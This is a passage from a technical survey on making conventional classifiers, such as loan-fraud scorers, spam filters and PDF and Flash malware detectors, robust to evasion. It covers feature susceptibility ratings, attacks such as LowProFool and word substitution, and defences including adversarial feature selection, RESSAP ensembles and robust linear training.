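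An adversary can also change a conserved feature while keeping the attack working. Tong and colleagues wrote certain keywords in a PDF as hexadecimal codes, which PDF readers accept but PDFRate's feature extraction missed. The script still ran, but the features that recorded it changed. A detector that used only the conserved features caught none of these files, while one trained on all features, with the conserved ones fixed in the simulation, caught 98%. So it seems safer to use conserved features to limit the simulated adversary than to rely on them alone for detection.

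Tong and colleagues defined the method only for yes/no features, and it needs a sandbox. Lenders have no sandbox for loan applications, but they can still ask what has to stay true for a fraud to succeed. For example, someone who wants $10,000 cannot get it by applying for $1,000.

### Ratings from the spread of honest data

Ratings computed from the training data are popular because they don't require studying the adversary. The simplest rating sets s_j to the feature's standard deviation σ_j, which is equivalent to using a uniform budget on standardised features. This uses a feature's natural variability as a stand-in for how easily it can be falsified.

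The choice makes more sense if the adversary mainly worries about standing out. An extra $5,000 is harder to notice in a feature that varies by tens of thousands among honest applicants than in one where nearly everybody has the same value. But this matters only if someone checks for unusual values.

Covariance extends the idea to pairs of features. The adversary may make any change δ whose *Mahalanobis distance*, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), is at most ε, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. A change counts as larger if it breaks the usual relationships between features than if it follows them.

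The German credit data mentioned earlier has a correlation of 0.62 between loan size and repayment period. With both features measured in standard deviations, raising both by 1 gives a distance of √(0.76/0.6156), or about 1.11. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 2.29. Raising only one gives 1.27, so by this measure it is easier to raise both features than to raise one alone.

Erdemir and colleagues use this distance to produce realistic attacks for training. They show that if the data are Gaussian, a smaller distance corresponds to a more plausible change. In one version they compute Σ from harmless inputs alone, which steers the simulated attacks towards harmless inputs. On Windows malware, this version came closer to the expert list's results than their other data-based budgets did at all but one budget size. It may therefore be a useful substitute when no expert is available.

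The Mahalanobis distance still measures how ordinary the falsified data look. Suppose that age and years at the current address are correlated. Raising both together then counts as a small change, even though an applicant can falsify only the years at his address. Raising the years alone counts as a larger change, although that is what he would do if nobody compared the two.

### Ratings from importance

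Two other popular ratings are a feature's correlation with the label and its Shapley value. The correlation, ρ_j, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the feature and the label follow a straight-line relationship. The *Shapley value* is the share of a classifier's output credited to the feature, computed by adding the features in different orders and averaging how much the output changes when that feature is added.

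Correlation and Shapley values both measure a feature's importance, and neither calculation involves an adversary. If a lender started demanding payslips, income would become harder to falsify, but its correlation with repayment in the existing data and its Shapley value in the existing classifier would stay the same.

Researchers do not even agree on which way importance should count. Erdemir and colleagues give important features larger budgets by making s_j proportional to |ρ_j| or to the size of the Shapley value. They reason that these features have more effect on the classifier's score. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, do the reverse. Their attack, LowProFool, looks for the change r that minimises

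L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

Here t is the answer the adversary wants, L is the classifier's loss for that answer, and v ⊙ r is the change r with each entry multiplied by that feature's importance v_j. Each v_j is proportional to |ρ_j|, so changes to important features incur larger penalties. The attack takes repeated small steps and keeps each feature within the range seen in the data. It returns the version with the smallest weighted change among those that fool the classifier.

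Ballet and colleagues illustrate the idea with an applicant who could change his salary or his number of pets. Suppose the correlations with repayment are 0.6 for salary and 0.1 for number of pets. With both features measured in standard deviations, Erdemir and colleagues' rule would let salary move six times as far as the number of pets. LowProFool would let the number of pets move six times as far as salary for the same penalty, so the ratio of the two allowed changes differs by a factor of 36 between the rules.

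The rules describe different adversaries. The larger budget for salary suits an adversary who can change any feature and targets those that affect the score most, but it ignores how hard each feature is to change. LowProFool assumes that an expert may review the application and will mainly check the important features, such as income, so the adversary leaves those alone and makes larger changes to the rest.

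LowProFool's assumption is closer to susceptibility, because the risk of being checked is a real disadvantage to the adversary. The assumption would poorly describe a lender who approves loans automatically without verifying stated income. Correlation is also only a stand-in for what an expert would check. Ballet and colleagues chose it for simplicity and say that other measures could be used.

On four credit datasets, LowProFool fooled the classifier for 86% to 97% of applicants. DeepFool, an attack designed for images that looks for the smallest unweighted change, succeeded almost every time. LowProFool's changes were about 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's on average, but they were smaller on all four datasets when features were weighted by importance. This shows that an attack can often succeed while mostly avoiding the important features. It is weaker evidence that the changes would escape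 notice, because LowProFool was built to minimise the same weighted measure used in the comparison, and no expert looked at the applications.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) reached a different result with another measure. It compared five attacks on several properties, including how much they change features that vary little among ordinary inputs. LowProFool changed such features more than DeepFool did. Overall, it was the most perceptible of the three attacks that had no fixed limit on the size of the change.

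Some attackers may prefer to change important features. *TabAttackBench* (2025) lists LowProFool alongside FIGA, an attack that changes the most influential features and needs no access to the model's parameters.

Erdemir and colleagues tested their defences against LowProFool. The budget based on correlation was the best of their uneven budgets at only two of the sizes they tried. This surprised them because LowProFool uses the same correlations. But the budget allows the largest changes to the features that LowProFool most avoids changing, so there was little reason to expect it to do best.

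Importance is still useful for deciding where to spend effort. A designer with 200 features might first get careful ratings for the 20 that the classifier relies on most. She should repeat this after robust training, which may move weight onto features that hardly mattered before.

### When one number per feature is not enough

Many features are easier to move in one direction than in the other. Chen and colleagues rated 20 of their 25 Twitter features as very easy to increase but harder to decrease, and four others, such as the number of hashtags, as the reverse. A single s_j would be wrong in one direction for all of these, so they set separate limits for decreases and increases, letting feature j move anywhere between x_j − l_j and x_j + h_j.

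How easily a feature can be falsified can also depend on its starting value. An applicant who earns $40,000 might claim $48,000 without raising doubts, while one who earns $8,000 would have to explain a claim of $16,000. Chen and colleagues allow for this by making the permitted range depend on the starting value. In one illustration, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes are easier in the middle than near the ends, and an adversary who starts at 0.7 can reach anything from 0.45 to 0.90. They also describe limits that depend on the whole input, such as allowing no changes to harmless inputs.

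Sometimes a feature cannot change unless others change with it. A loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an applicant cannot choose all four freely. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, use a credit dataset with 28 features and nine non-linear rules of this general kind. One of their attacks adds a penalty for every rule an input breaks and repairs the input after each step.

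In other cases a single action changes several features. An attacker who pads her network packets raises the total number of bytes, the average packet size and the bytes per second. Rating these features separately would let a simulated adversary raise one and lower another, which padding cannot do. It is better to rate how easy the action is and list the features it changes.

### Filling in a rating table

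A designer can combine the more reliable of these methods as follows:

1. For each feature, write down who supplies the value and who checks it.
2. Write down what the adversary has to keep for the attack to be worth making.
3. Price a change in each direction, starting from the kind of input that the adversary would want to disguise. Use the cheapest method anyone can think of, because it is safer to underestimate her costs than to overestimate them.
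4. Find the features that have to change together and rate the action that changes them.
5. Compare the ratings with past attacks and raise any that turn out to be too low. Do not lower a rating just because no attack on record has changed the feature.
6. Repeat this whenever the checks change.

The table below applies this to an invented lender, with made-up prices. The applicant wants to borrow $10,000 and does not intend to repay it. One unit of budget is $100.

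| Feature | Source and check | Helpful direction | Change per $100 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | Applicant, with a payslip | Up | $8,000 | Price of a forged payslip; the claim has to suit his job |
| Years at current address | Applicant, unchecked | Up | Any number up to his age | Costs nothing, but cannot exceed his age |
| Bank balance on the day | Bank statement | Up | $2,000 | Fee for borrowing the money for a week |
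| Amount requested | Applicant | Down | $100 | He loses a dollar for every dollar he does not request |
| Late payments in the past two years | Credit bureau | Down | 0 | Assumes no fraud at the bureau |

The rating should depend on more than whether the applicant can change a feature. He can enter any number for the amount requested, but a lower one defeats his purpose, so this feature gets a low rating. The bank balance gets a high rating because he can raise it quite easily, even though the statement is genuine and the bank would confirm it.

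The table covers only changes in the direction that should help him. Understating his income would take no effort, and a complicated classifier might happen to give him a better score for it, so the designer should either add ratings for the other direction or make sure that lower income never improves the score.

If she trains on standardised features, she also has to divide each rating by that feature's standard deviation. With standard deviations of $20,000 for income and $4,000 for the bank balance, the ratings become 0.4 and 0.5. Income is now rated slightly harder to falsify than the balance, although in dollars it was rated four times as easy.

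Finally, she has to decide whether the applicant can make all the changes at once. If the budget of one unit applies to each feature separately, he can forge the payslip, borrow for the bank statement and trim his request, for $300 in total. If he has only $100 for all the changes together, he has to choose between them or make smaller changes where he can. He can still add years at his address for free.

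## Removing, reweighting and combining features

The simplest way to use a rating table is to delete every feature that is easy to falsify. The hypothetical lender would drop stated income, years at the current address and bank balance. It would then base its decision on only late payments and the amount requested, so a forged payslip would not help an applicant.

Deleting features reduces accuracy most when the easily falsified features are also the most informative. The home-loan classifier of Kireev and colleagues did little better than guessing without the features their adversary could change. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common the attack is. Suppose deleting stated income makes a lender turn away 30 more good customers per 1,000 applicants, losing $1,000 of profit on each, and each successful forger costs the lender $10,000. Deletion then costs $30,000 per 1,000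 applicants, so it pays only if it stops more than three forgers in that group.

A classifier with few features also depends heavily on accurate ratings of how easily those features can be falsified. Tong and colleagues had a PDF detector that used only conserved features, and it failed once they found a way to change those features.

### How ordinary feature selection helps the adversary

Designers often remove features for reasons unrelated to adversaries, such as speed or a shortage of training data. They usually look for a small set that preserves accuracy on unfalsified data, which can make the classifier easier to evade.

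Suppose the words "prize", "winner", "claim" and "urgent" appear together in nearly all of a spammer's messages and in no legitimate mail. A filter with a weight of 1 for each word and b = −1.5 gives such a message a score of 2.5, so the spammer has to remove three words to get it through. Each word identifies the same messages, so ordinary feature selection may keep only "prize", with a weight of 1 and b = −0.5. Accuracy on unaltered mail stays the same, but the spammer now has to remove only one word.

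In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Fei Zhang and colleagues choose features with both aims in mind. They look for the set θ of m features that maximises

G(θ) + λ·S(θ)

where G is clean accuracy, S is the minimal evasion cost averaged over the malicious examples, and λ sets how much that cost counts. For a filter with yes/no words as features, S is the average number of words the spammer has to change.

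There are too many possible sets to try them all, so they build one up a feature at a time:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each unused feature in turn to the current set, train a classifier, and estimate G and S on examples held back from training.
3. Divide each S by the largest S among the candidates, and keep the feature with the highest G + λS.
4. Repeat until the set has m features.

The search can also run backwards, starting with every feature and deleting one at a time. Suppose that in a forward search with λ = 0.5, adding "refund" would give 96% accuracy and force an attacker to change four words to evade detection, while adding "invoice" would give 95% accuracy and force five changes. "Refund" scores 0.96 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 1.36 and "invoice" scores 0.95 + 0.5 × 5/5 = 1.45, so this method adds "invoice" where ordinary selection would add "refund".

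The method is slow because it has to attack every candidate classifier, and choosing 100 words out of 500 involves 45,050 candidate sets. For a linear classifier with score g(x) and a straight-line distance, the nearest point on the boundary is x − g(x)·w/‖w‖². For other classifiers, Zhang and colleagues search by small steps, once from the malicious input and once from the nearest legitimate example, and keep the result that changes the malicious input less.

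They tested the method on the TREC 2007 collection of emails, with 500 words as the full set of features and a linear support vector machine as the filter. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per message, and the filter was set to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the new method and ordinary feature selection did about equally well. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more spam, whether the spammer knew the filter exactly or had to practise on a substitute trained on 500 emails. The method delayed evasion but did not prevent it, since with 20 changes even the spammer with the substitute could get nearly every message through, provided he knew which words the filter used.

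The results on malicious PDFs were weaker. Zhang and colleagues started from 114 keyword counts and let the adversary add up to 50 keywords but remove none. Their method did better on average, but the results varied so much between runs that few differences were statistically significant against an adversary who knew the detector. Against an adversary who had only a substitute for the detector, the differences were significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the adversary could add more than about three keywords.

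In the PDF test, the method mostly kept keywords that are more frequent in malicious files. This makes sense when the adversary can only raise keyword counts, because she can easily add keywords to match a harmless file that has many of them, but she can't remove those already in her own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could select features by this property directly, without simulating attacks. A rating table with separate entries for increases and decreases would give designers the information they need.

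Apart from the ban on removing keywords, both tests treated every change as equally difficult for the adversary, so they don't show how much accounting for differences in difficulty would add. The objective could include these differences if S were the minimum total difficulty of evasion, with the difficulty of each change taken from the rating table. The search would then no longer favour a word merely because it gives the spammer one more thing to delete.

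### Swapping one word for another

Counting the words a spammer must change can badly overestimate how hard it is for him to evade a filter. If "money" gets his message blocked, he can write "cash" or "m0ney" and lose nothing. Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), call this *feature cross-substitution*. It is especially easy after feature selection. If the designer dropped "cash" from the feature set because it was rare in the training spam, the swap removes the weight of "money" from the score and adds nothing.

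Li and Vorobeychik model such swaps by grouping features into *equivalence classes*, such as synonyms or words that differ by a few letters, and giving the adversary a smaller penalty for a change within a class. In simulated attacks on emails from Enron, evasion was much easier under this model than under one that penalizes all changes equally, and larger classes made it easier still.

They then measured how the number of features affects evasion. They ranked words by the difference between their frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail, kept the top n (from 5 to 1,000 for the Enron emails), and trained four kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and a neural network. On unaltered mail, the error typically stopped falling at some number of words, where a designer would normally stop adding them. Under attack, the best number was usually larger, and the error was higher.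 A later extension, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), found that the error rose further when the spammer could alter three or four letters of a word instead of two.

Their first remedy is to combine each equivalence class into one feature, which is 1 if the message contains any member of the class. Suppose a filter has a weight of 2 for "money" and a bias b = −1. A message that contains the word scores 1, and the spammer can lower the score to −1 by writing "cash" instead. If the filter gives the same weight to a single feature for "money", "cash" and "m0ney", the swap leaves the score at 1. The spammer now has to avoid the subject or find a word outside the class, so the combined feature is harder to falsify than the separate ones.

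On the Enron emails, this remedy often did significantly better than two earlier defences by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, which also treat filtering as a game against the spammer. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, a collection built around a linguistics mailing list, where an ordinary support vector machine already had a fairly low error. The poor result may be because combining words discards the differences between them. A legitimate sender may well write "money" but has little reason to write "m0ney", and a filter with the combined feature can't use that difference.

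The second remedy keeps the words separate and lets training decide how many to use. It chooses the weights w that minimise

α·Σ_legitimate ℓ(−w·x) + (1 − α)·Σ_malicious ℓ(w·F(x; w)) + λ·Σ_j |w_j|

Here ℓ is the hinge loss written as a function of the margin, α balances the two kinds of error, and F(x; w) is the message the spammer would send in place of x against a classifier with weights w. If every disguise he finds exceeds his budget, he sends x unchanged. The last term sets many weights to zero, which removes the corresponding features. The middle term grows when removing features makes evasion easy, which limits how many features training removes.

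Li and Vorobeychik train a classifier by alternating between two steps. They find the best weights against a list of known attacks, then work out how spammers would respond to those weights and add the responses to the list. To save time, they replace the malicious messages with 100 representative ones. This method had lower error than the combined features and the earlier defences on all three of their datasets. It also used more features as the adversary became stronger, which fits their finding that small feature sets help the adversary.

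The method needs too much computation for most real filters. In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik reported that it could handle only dozens of features, while a simpler procedure worked nearly as well and could handle thousands. Like the procedure of Tong and colleagues, the simpler one repeatedly retrains the classifier on simulated attacks until no new disguises appear. This usually took 5 to 20 rounds.

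### Evening out the weights

Deleting a feature sets its weight to zero, but a designer can instead reduce the weight without eliminating it. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) proposes doing this for linear spam filters by training a first classifier, using it to rescale the features, and training a second classifier on the rescaled features.

Rescaling has an effect because training usually penalises large weights. If the designer multiplies feature j by r_j before the second round and the second classifier gives it a weight of v_j, the equivalent weight on the original feature is u_j = r_j·v_j. A squared penalty of v_j² then equals (u_j/r_j)², so a smaller r_j increases the penalty for the same u_j. To spread the weight more evenly, the designer needs a small r_j wherever the first classifier's weight is large.

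For example, suppose that spam and legitimate mail differ on average by 2 on feature 1 and by 1 on feature 2. Training chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that put the two classes' average scores 1 point apart, which are 0.4 and 0.2. If the designer divides each feature by the square root of its first weight (a rule chosen for this example) and trains again, the new weights on the original features are both 1/3. An adversary who can change one feature by one unit can then lower the score by at most 0.33, compared with 0.4 before.

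*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kolcz and Teo's method made spam filters more resilient with fairly little computation. The method wouldn't help an ordinary decision tree, which splits examples the same way whatever the scale of a feature.

However, the evenness of a classifier's weights is a poor guide to its security. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 examples each and gave each an evenness score, from 0 if one feature has all the weight to 1 if all the weights are equal in size. The scores had almost no correlation with the average number of changes needed to evade the classifiers, although the researchers had expected more even weights to make evasion harder. They suggest that this is because the score is calculated without the data. For example, a filter may give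 ten words equal weight, but if a typical spam message contains only two of them and barely crosses the threshold, the spammer needs to remove only one.

Evenness also ignores how hard each feature is to falsify. Moving weight from a credit bureau's record to an applicant's unchecked claim about how long he has lived at his address may make the weights more even, but it makes fraud easier. The designer could instead base r_j on the ratings, making it smaller for features that are easier to falsify. This is close to putting susceptibility into the training objective.

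### A random choice of classifiers

A designer can also spread the weight across features by combining several classifiers. *Multiple Classifier Systems under Attack* (2010) examined whether a combination of spam filters would have more uniform weights than a single filter. It considered two standard ways of producing the filters: training each on a random sample of the examples, and training each on a random subset of the features.

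In June 2026, Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues presented RESSAP, which picks the subsets by scoring the features and then uses a random few of the resulting classifiers for each query. The aim is to make it harder for an adversary who sees only the answers to work out where the decision boundary lies. RESSAP starts from a classifier that the designer has already trained and proceeds as follows:

1. Score each feature by how much the classifier relies on it and how little random noise in it affects the accuracy.
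2. Build t subsets of increasing size from the top of the rankings.
3. Add random noise to the training data for each subset and train a sub-model on it.
4. For each query, pick k of the sub-models at random, add up the probabilities they give for each class, and return the class with the highest total.

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues ran the test on 600 artificial examples with ten features, each labelled by whether the length of its feature vector was above the median. They set t to 10 and k to a third of t. The attack searched for the boundary by sending inputs along different feature directions and narrowing down where the answer changed. The last column of the table gives the share of inputs on which the attack needed more queries than against the original support vector machine.

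| Version | Clean accuracy | Successful attacks | More queries than original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% | |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% | 78.1% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% | 61.4% |
| RESSAP without random choice | 96.5% | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% | 68.3% |

The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%, and accuracy on clean data rose. Feature selection made the largest difference to both accuracy and robustness. The random choice lowered the success rate by only about three points and did more to slow the attack down.

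Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from one small artificial dataset, and they did not compare RESSAP with other defences. The sub-models are also less diverse than one might expect from their number. Each subset takes features from the top of a ranking, so all subsets built from the same ranking share its first feature. An adversary who can falsify that feature affects all of those sub-models. Randomness can even help her, because an input that fails once may pass when she sends it again.

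### What RESSAP's score leaves out

RESSAP's main score for feature j is

FSRI(j) = importance share + (1 − noise share)

The designer computes a feature's importance share by shuffling its values among the examples, measuring the drop in accuracy, and dividing it by the sum of the drops for all the features. She computes the noise share the same way, but adds small random noise to the feature instead of shuffling it, and uses the absolute change in accuracy instead of the drop. RESSAP ranks the features by FSRI for half of the subsets, by importance alone for a quarter, and by 1 − noise share for the remaining quarter.

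The importance shares add up to 1, and so do the noise shares, so the average FSRI is always 1. A feature that the classifier ignores has a share of 0 in both, which gives it an average FSRI of 1. In the quarter of the subsets that use 1 − noise share alone, an ignored feature gets the highest possible score.

The score also doesn't reflect what an adversary can change. The table below uses invented shares to apply the score to a lender who doesn't verify income. The classifier depends on whether an applicant has any late payments, so a little noise in the number of late payments changes many answers.

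| Feature | Can the applicant falsify it? | Importance share | Noise share | FSRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Easily | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Years at current address | Easily | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Number of pets | Easily | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Late payments (credit bureau) | No | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Stated income ranks first and the bureau's record last, below the number of pets, which the classifier doesn't use. The lender needs nearly the opposite order. The noise test would be useful if the danger were random error in the bureau's records, but a fraudster picks the feature and the direction that help him, and his changes need not be small.

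A designer could partly fix this by replacing the random noise with the most harmful change that the rating table permits. If the shares of the resulting damage were 0.8 for income, 0.2 for years at the address and 0 for the other two, the bureau's record would score 1.4 and income 0.7. The number of pets would still score 1, ahead of income, so she would also have to exclude features with no importance. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues didn't test a version like this. Their simulated adversary could change any feature, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where some features can't be changed.

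### When only new features help

Sometimes no choice of features or weights is enough, because the adversary can give a malicious input the same feature values as an honest one. Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) argue in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* that this was true of their detector for malicious files in Flash, a format then widely used for video and games on websites. The detector's 50 features were counts of elements in a file's structure and compiled script.

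They tested several classifiers on these counts, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files. After 100 changes to the counts, the attack got every malicious file past the support vector machines. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still caught 40%. However, Maiorca and colleagues had designed the attack against a different classifier, so a better attack might have got more files past the random forest. Adding 3,000 falsified examples to the training data and retraining the classifiers improved robustness only slightly.

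To explain the failure, they split the damage from an attack into two parts. Let f* be the best possible classifier for unaltered inputs and f′ the best possible one for falsified inputs. Write E for the error on unaltered inputs and E_a for the error under attack. Then

E_a(f*) − E(f*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f*)] + [E_a(f*) − E_a(f′)]

Suppose an attack raises the error of f* from 2% to 50%, while f′ would have an error of 30% under attack. Retraining can remove at most 20 of the 48 percentage points of added error. The other 28 come from falsified inputs that look like genuine ones, and Maiorca and colleagues call this part the *feature vulnerability*.

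They estimated feature vulnerability from the overlap between the harmless and the falsified feature vectors. The overlap is 0 if the two groups are completely separate and 1 if they have the same distribution. Half the overlap is an upper limit on the error of the best possible classifier. After 100 changes, the attack had raised this limit by 0.076 for the original classifier and by 0.131 for the retrained one. Retraining made the falsified files more like the harmless ones, as one would expect if the adversary has to imitate harmless files more closely to pass.

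The argument is sound, but the evidence that it explains this failure is weaker. An upper limit on the error rose by 0.131, which is far from showing complete overlap, and the estimate relies on strong assumptions about the shape of the data. Adding the falsified examples also barely reduced accuracy on unaltered files, which Maiorca and colleagues themselves take to mean that those examples were still considerably different from harmless ones. They also generated the extra examples in advance and retrained only once, so more rounds might have helped. Li and Vorobeychik repeat the process until the adversary finds nothing new.

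A weakness of the Flash features was that, according to Maiorca and colleagues, none was both much more common in malicious files than in harmless ones and impossible for the adversary to remove. Tong and colleagues' PDF detectors did have conserved features, which helps to explain why retraining worked on them.

Before training, a designer can check each malicious example to see whether the rating table would let the adversary turn it into a copy of an honest one. If a fraudster can match an honest applicant in every field on the form, the lender's classifier has to give both the same answer, however she trains it. She then needs a measurement that he can't match as easily, such as income confirmed by the employer. For Flash files, she could run the file and record what it does, as the earlier detector FlashDetect did.

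## Training a linear classifier with susceptibility in the objective

A designer can include the susceptibility ratings in the loss, so that training trades off accuracy against safety directly. If she instead deletes or rescales features before training, she has to decide in advance how much information to give up for safety. For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra turn the new loss into one with an ordinary penalty on large weights, except that the strength of the penalty differs for each weight.

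### From a rating to a price

Suppose the adversary can move each feature j by up to εs_j in either direction, and can move all of them at once. After a change δ, the hinge loss on an example x with label y is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) − y·Σ_j w_jδ_j)

The adversary wants the last sum, y·Σ_j w_jδ_j, to be as negative as possible. Each term involves only one feature, so she can deal with the features one at a time. The lowest value of y·w_jδ_j is −εs_j|w_j|, which she gets by moving feature j its full distance in the harmful direction, δ_j = −yεs_j·sign(w_j). Adding up the terms gives the worst loss:

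max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε·Σ_j s_j|w_j|)

This expression no longer contains the inner maximum of the min-max problem, so the designer can minimise its average with standard convex optimisation methods. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, use the uniform version, in which every s_j is 1. They point out that the worst change is the same for every example in a class, because it depends only on the signs of the weights.

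Each unit of weight on feature j now reduces the margin on every example by εs_j, which is zero for an immutable feature. This penalty is why classifier C was safer than B in the earlier three-classifier example.

A simple test shows which features are worth using. Let μ_j be the average of y·x_j over the training examples, so a large positive μ_j means that high values point to malicious inputs. When all the weights and b are zero, every example has a loss of 1. Adding a little weight to feature j lowers the average loss at a rate of |μ_j| and raises it at a rate of εs_j, so it helps only if |μ_j| is larger than εs_j. If malicious inputs average 1.5 on a feature, legitimate ones average −1.5, and the adversary can move the feature by 2, the feature fails the test because she can more than cancel its evidence. The test is only a first guide, because later in training the averages include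 only examples that still have a loss.

The formula needs two changes for most real uses. First, only the malicious inputs are falsified in an evasion attack, so the penalty should apply only to examples with y = +1. The designer can then recover part of the lost margin by raising b, but the classifier will flag more legitimate inputs. Second, the ratings may differ by direction. If the adversary can lower feature j by l_j per unit of budget and raise it by h_j, the penalty per unit of weight should be εl_j for a positive weight and εh_j for a negative one. For example, if a filter puts a positive weight on urgent phrases, the penalty should depend on how easily a phisher can remove them.

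### How the type of budget shapes the weights

The formula above gives the adversary a separate allowance for every feature. A *weighted squared budget* limits the changes together:

Σ_j (δ_j/s_j)² ≤ ε²

Write u_j = δ_j/s_j. The change in the score is then Σ_j s_jw_ju_j, where u can be any vector of length ε or less. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can fall no lower than −ε times the length of the vector with entries s_jw_j. The penalty is therefore

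ε·√(Σ_j s_j²w_j²)

If the adversary has a single budget ε for all her changes, the limit is Σ_j |δ_j|/s_j ≤ ε. As Lowd and Meek showed, her best attack spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost, which here is the one with the largest s_j|w_j|. The penalty is ε times that value.

The three penalties lead to different weights. Suppose a phishing site typically scores 2 on urgent wording and 1 on how new its domain is, while a legitimate site scores −2 and −1. A phisher can change the wording score by 2 per unit of budget and the domain score by 0.5. The designer wants a margin of 1 before any attack, so 2w_1 + w_2 = 1, and chooses the weights that minimize the penalty.

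| Budget | Penalty | Weight on wording | Weight on domain | Size of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate allowances | ε·Σ s_j\|w_j\| | 0 | 1 | 0.50ε |
| Weighted squared | ε·√(Σ s_j²w_j²) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45ε |
| One pot of money | ε·max s_j\|w_j\| | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33ε |

With separate allowances, a unit of weight on wording adds 2 points of margin and a penalty of 2ε, or ε per point. The domain adds a penalty of only 0.5ε per point. These rates stay the same however much weight a feature already has, so mixing the two never helps, and wording gets a weight of exactly zero because its penalty per point is higher. This is why the penalty produces sparse weights.

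The squared penalty rises very slowly at first, because its rate of increase in w_j is proportional to s_j²w_j, which is zero when w_j is zero and some other feature already carries weight. The first small amount of weight on wording therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, and an informative feature like this one gets some weight even if it is easy to falsify. With a single pot of money, the penalty depends only on the largest s_j|w_j|, so the designer can raise the other weights without increasing the penalty until their values of s_j|w_j| match the largest. In this example, the weights end up inversely proportional to the susceptibilities.

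Wrong ratings would matter most when each feature has a separate allowance. If the designer had assumed both features were equally easy to change, she would have put all the weight on wording (w_1 = 0.5), because it is more informative. The real phisher could then lower the margin by ε instead of 0.5ε.

### When the adversary deletes features

An adversary can falsify data by deleting a feature, which sets it to zero, as when a spammer removes a word or an intruder silences a sensor. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains a linear classifier against an adversary who may delete any K features of each example.

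Feature j contributes y·w_jx_j to the margin, so the adversary does the most harm by deleting the K features that contribute most. Suppose four features contribute 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and b is zero. If the adversary can delete any two, she deletes the features that contribute 3 and 2, and the margin falls from 6.5 to 1.5.

Writing out every possible set of deletions would make training unmanageable. Globerson and Roweis instead express the damage as the smallest value of

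K·z + Σ_j v_j

where no v_j is negative and z + v_j is at least the contribution of feature j. In the example, z = 2 and v = (1, 0, 0, 0) give 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the sum of the two largest contributions. With this substitution, training becomes a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. It has roughly one variable for each entry in the training table, and Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand examples with a thousand features.

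They tried the method on very small training sets. After training on 50 emails from a public spam collection with 57 features, it had a lower error than a support vector machine even when no features were missing. On handwritten digits, its error rose more slowly as they deleted more pixels. But they deleted the pixels at random, which is much less harmful than choosing the worst ones, so the digit results are good evidence about broken sensors and weaker evidence about adversaries. With 50 pixels missing, increasing K improved performance at telling 4s from 7s only up to K = 25.

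#### Deletions with different costs

Globerson and Roweis treat every deletion alike. Suppose instead that deleting the four contributions above takes 4, 1, 1 and 1 units of effort, and that the adversary has 2 units to spend. She can't delete the 3, which takes 4 units. Her best choice is to delete the 2 and the 1, which leaves a margin of 3.5.

She now faces a *knapsack problem*, which means fitting the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Deleting the largest contributions first no longer always works, and neither does deleting those that do the most damage per unit of budget. With a budget of 5, the second rule would have her delete the 2 and the 1 first. The 3 would then exceed her remaining budget, so she would delete the 0.5 and leave a margin of 3. She would do better to delete the 3 and the 2, which uses the whole budget and leaves a margin of 1.5.

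Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, give each feature its own value v_j and let the adversary delete any set of features whose values add up to N or less. With 57 features of equal value and 10 deletions allowed, the exact training problem would have about 43 billion constraints per example. Dekel and colleagues reduce this to a manageable linear program by letting the adversary delete part of a feature, though she never needs to split more than one. In the example with a budget of 5, she would delete the features contributing 2 and 1 and three-quarters of the feature contributing 3, leaving a margin of 1.25 instead of the true worst case of 1.5. The simplification can therefore overstate the damage but not understate it, and it is exact when every value is 0 or 1.

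Dekel and colleagues define v_j as the importance of feature j, although it resembles a measure of how hard the feature is to falsify. In their main experiments, they computed v_j from how much information a single threshold on feature j gives about the label, so the most informative features were the hardest to delete. They justify this by suggesting that an operator could protect important features better, for example by using more reliable sensors for the central pixels of an image. Such protection is plausible for a camera, but not for an applicant's stated income.

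The results depended heavily on the choice of values. When Dekel and colleagues gave every pixel the same value on one set of handwritten digits, the adversary could severely harm the performance of all the classifiers they tried, even with a small N. With the importance-based values, their method did significantly better than Globerson and Roweis's on digits and about as well on spam. Their simulated adversary chose deletions by damage per unit of value, the rule that fell short in the example, so an adversary with a better rule might have done more harm.

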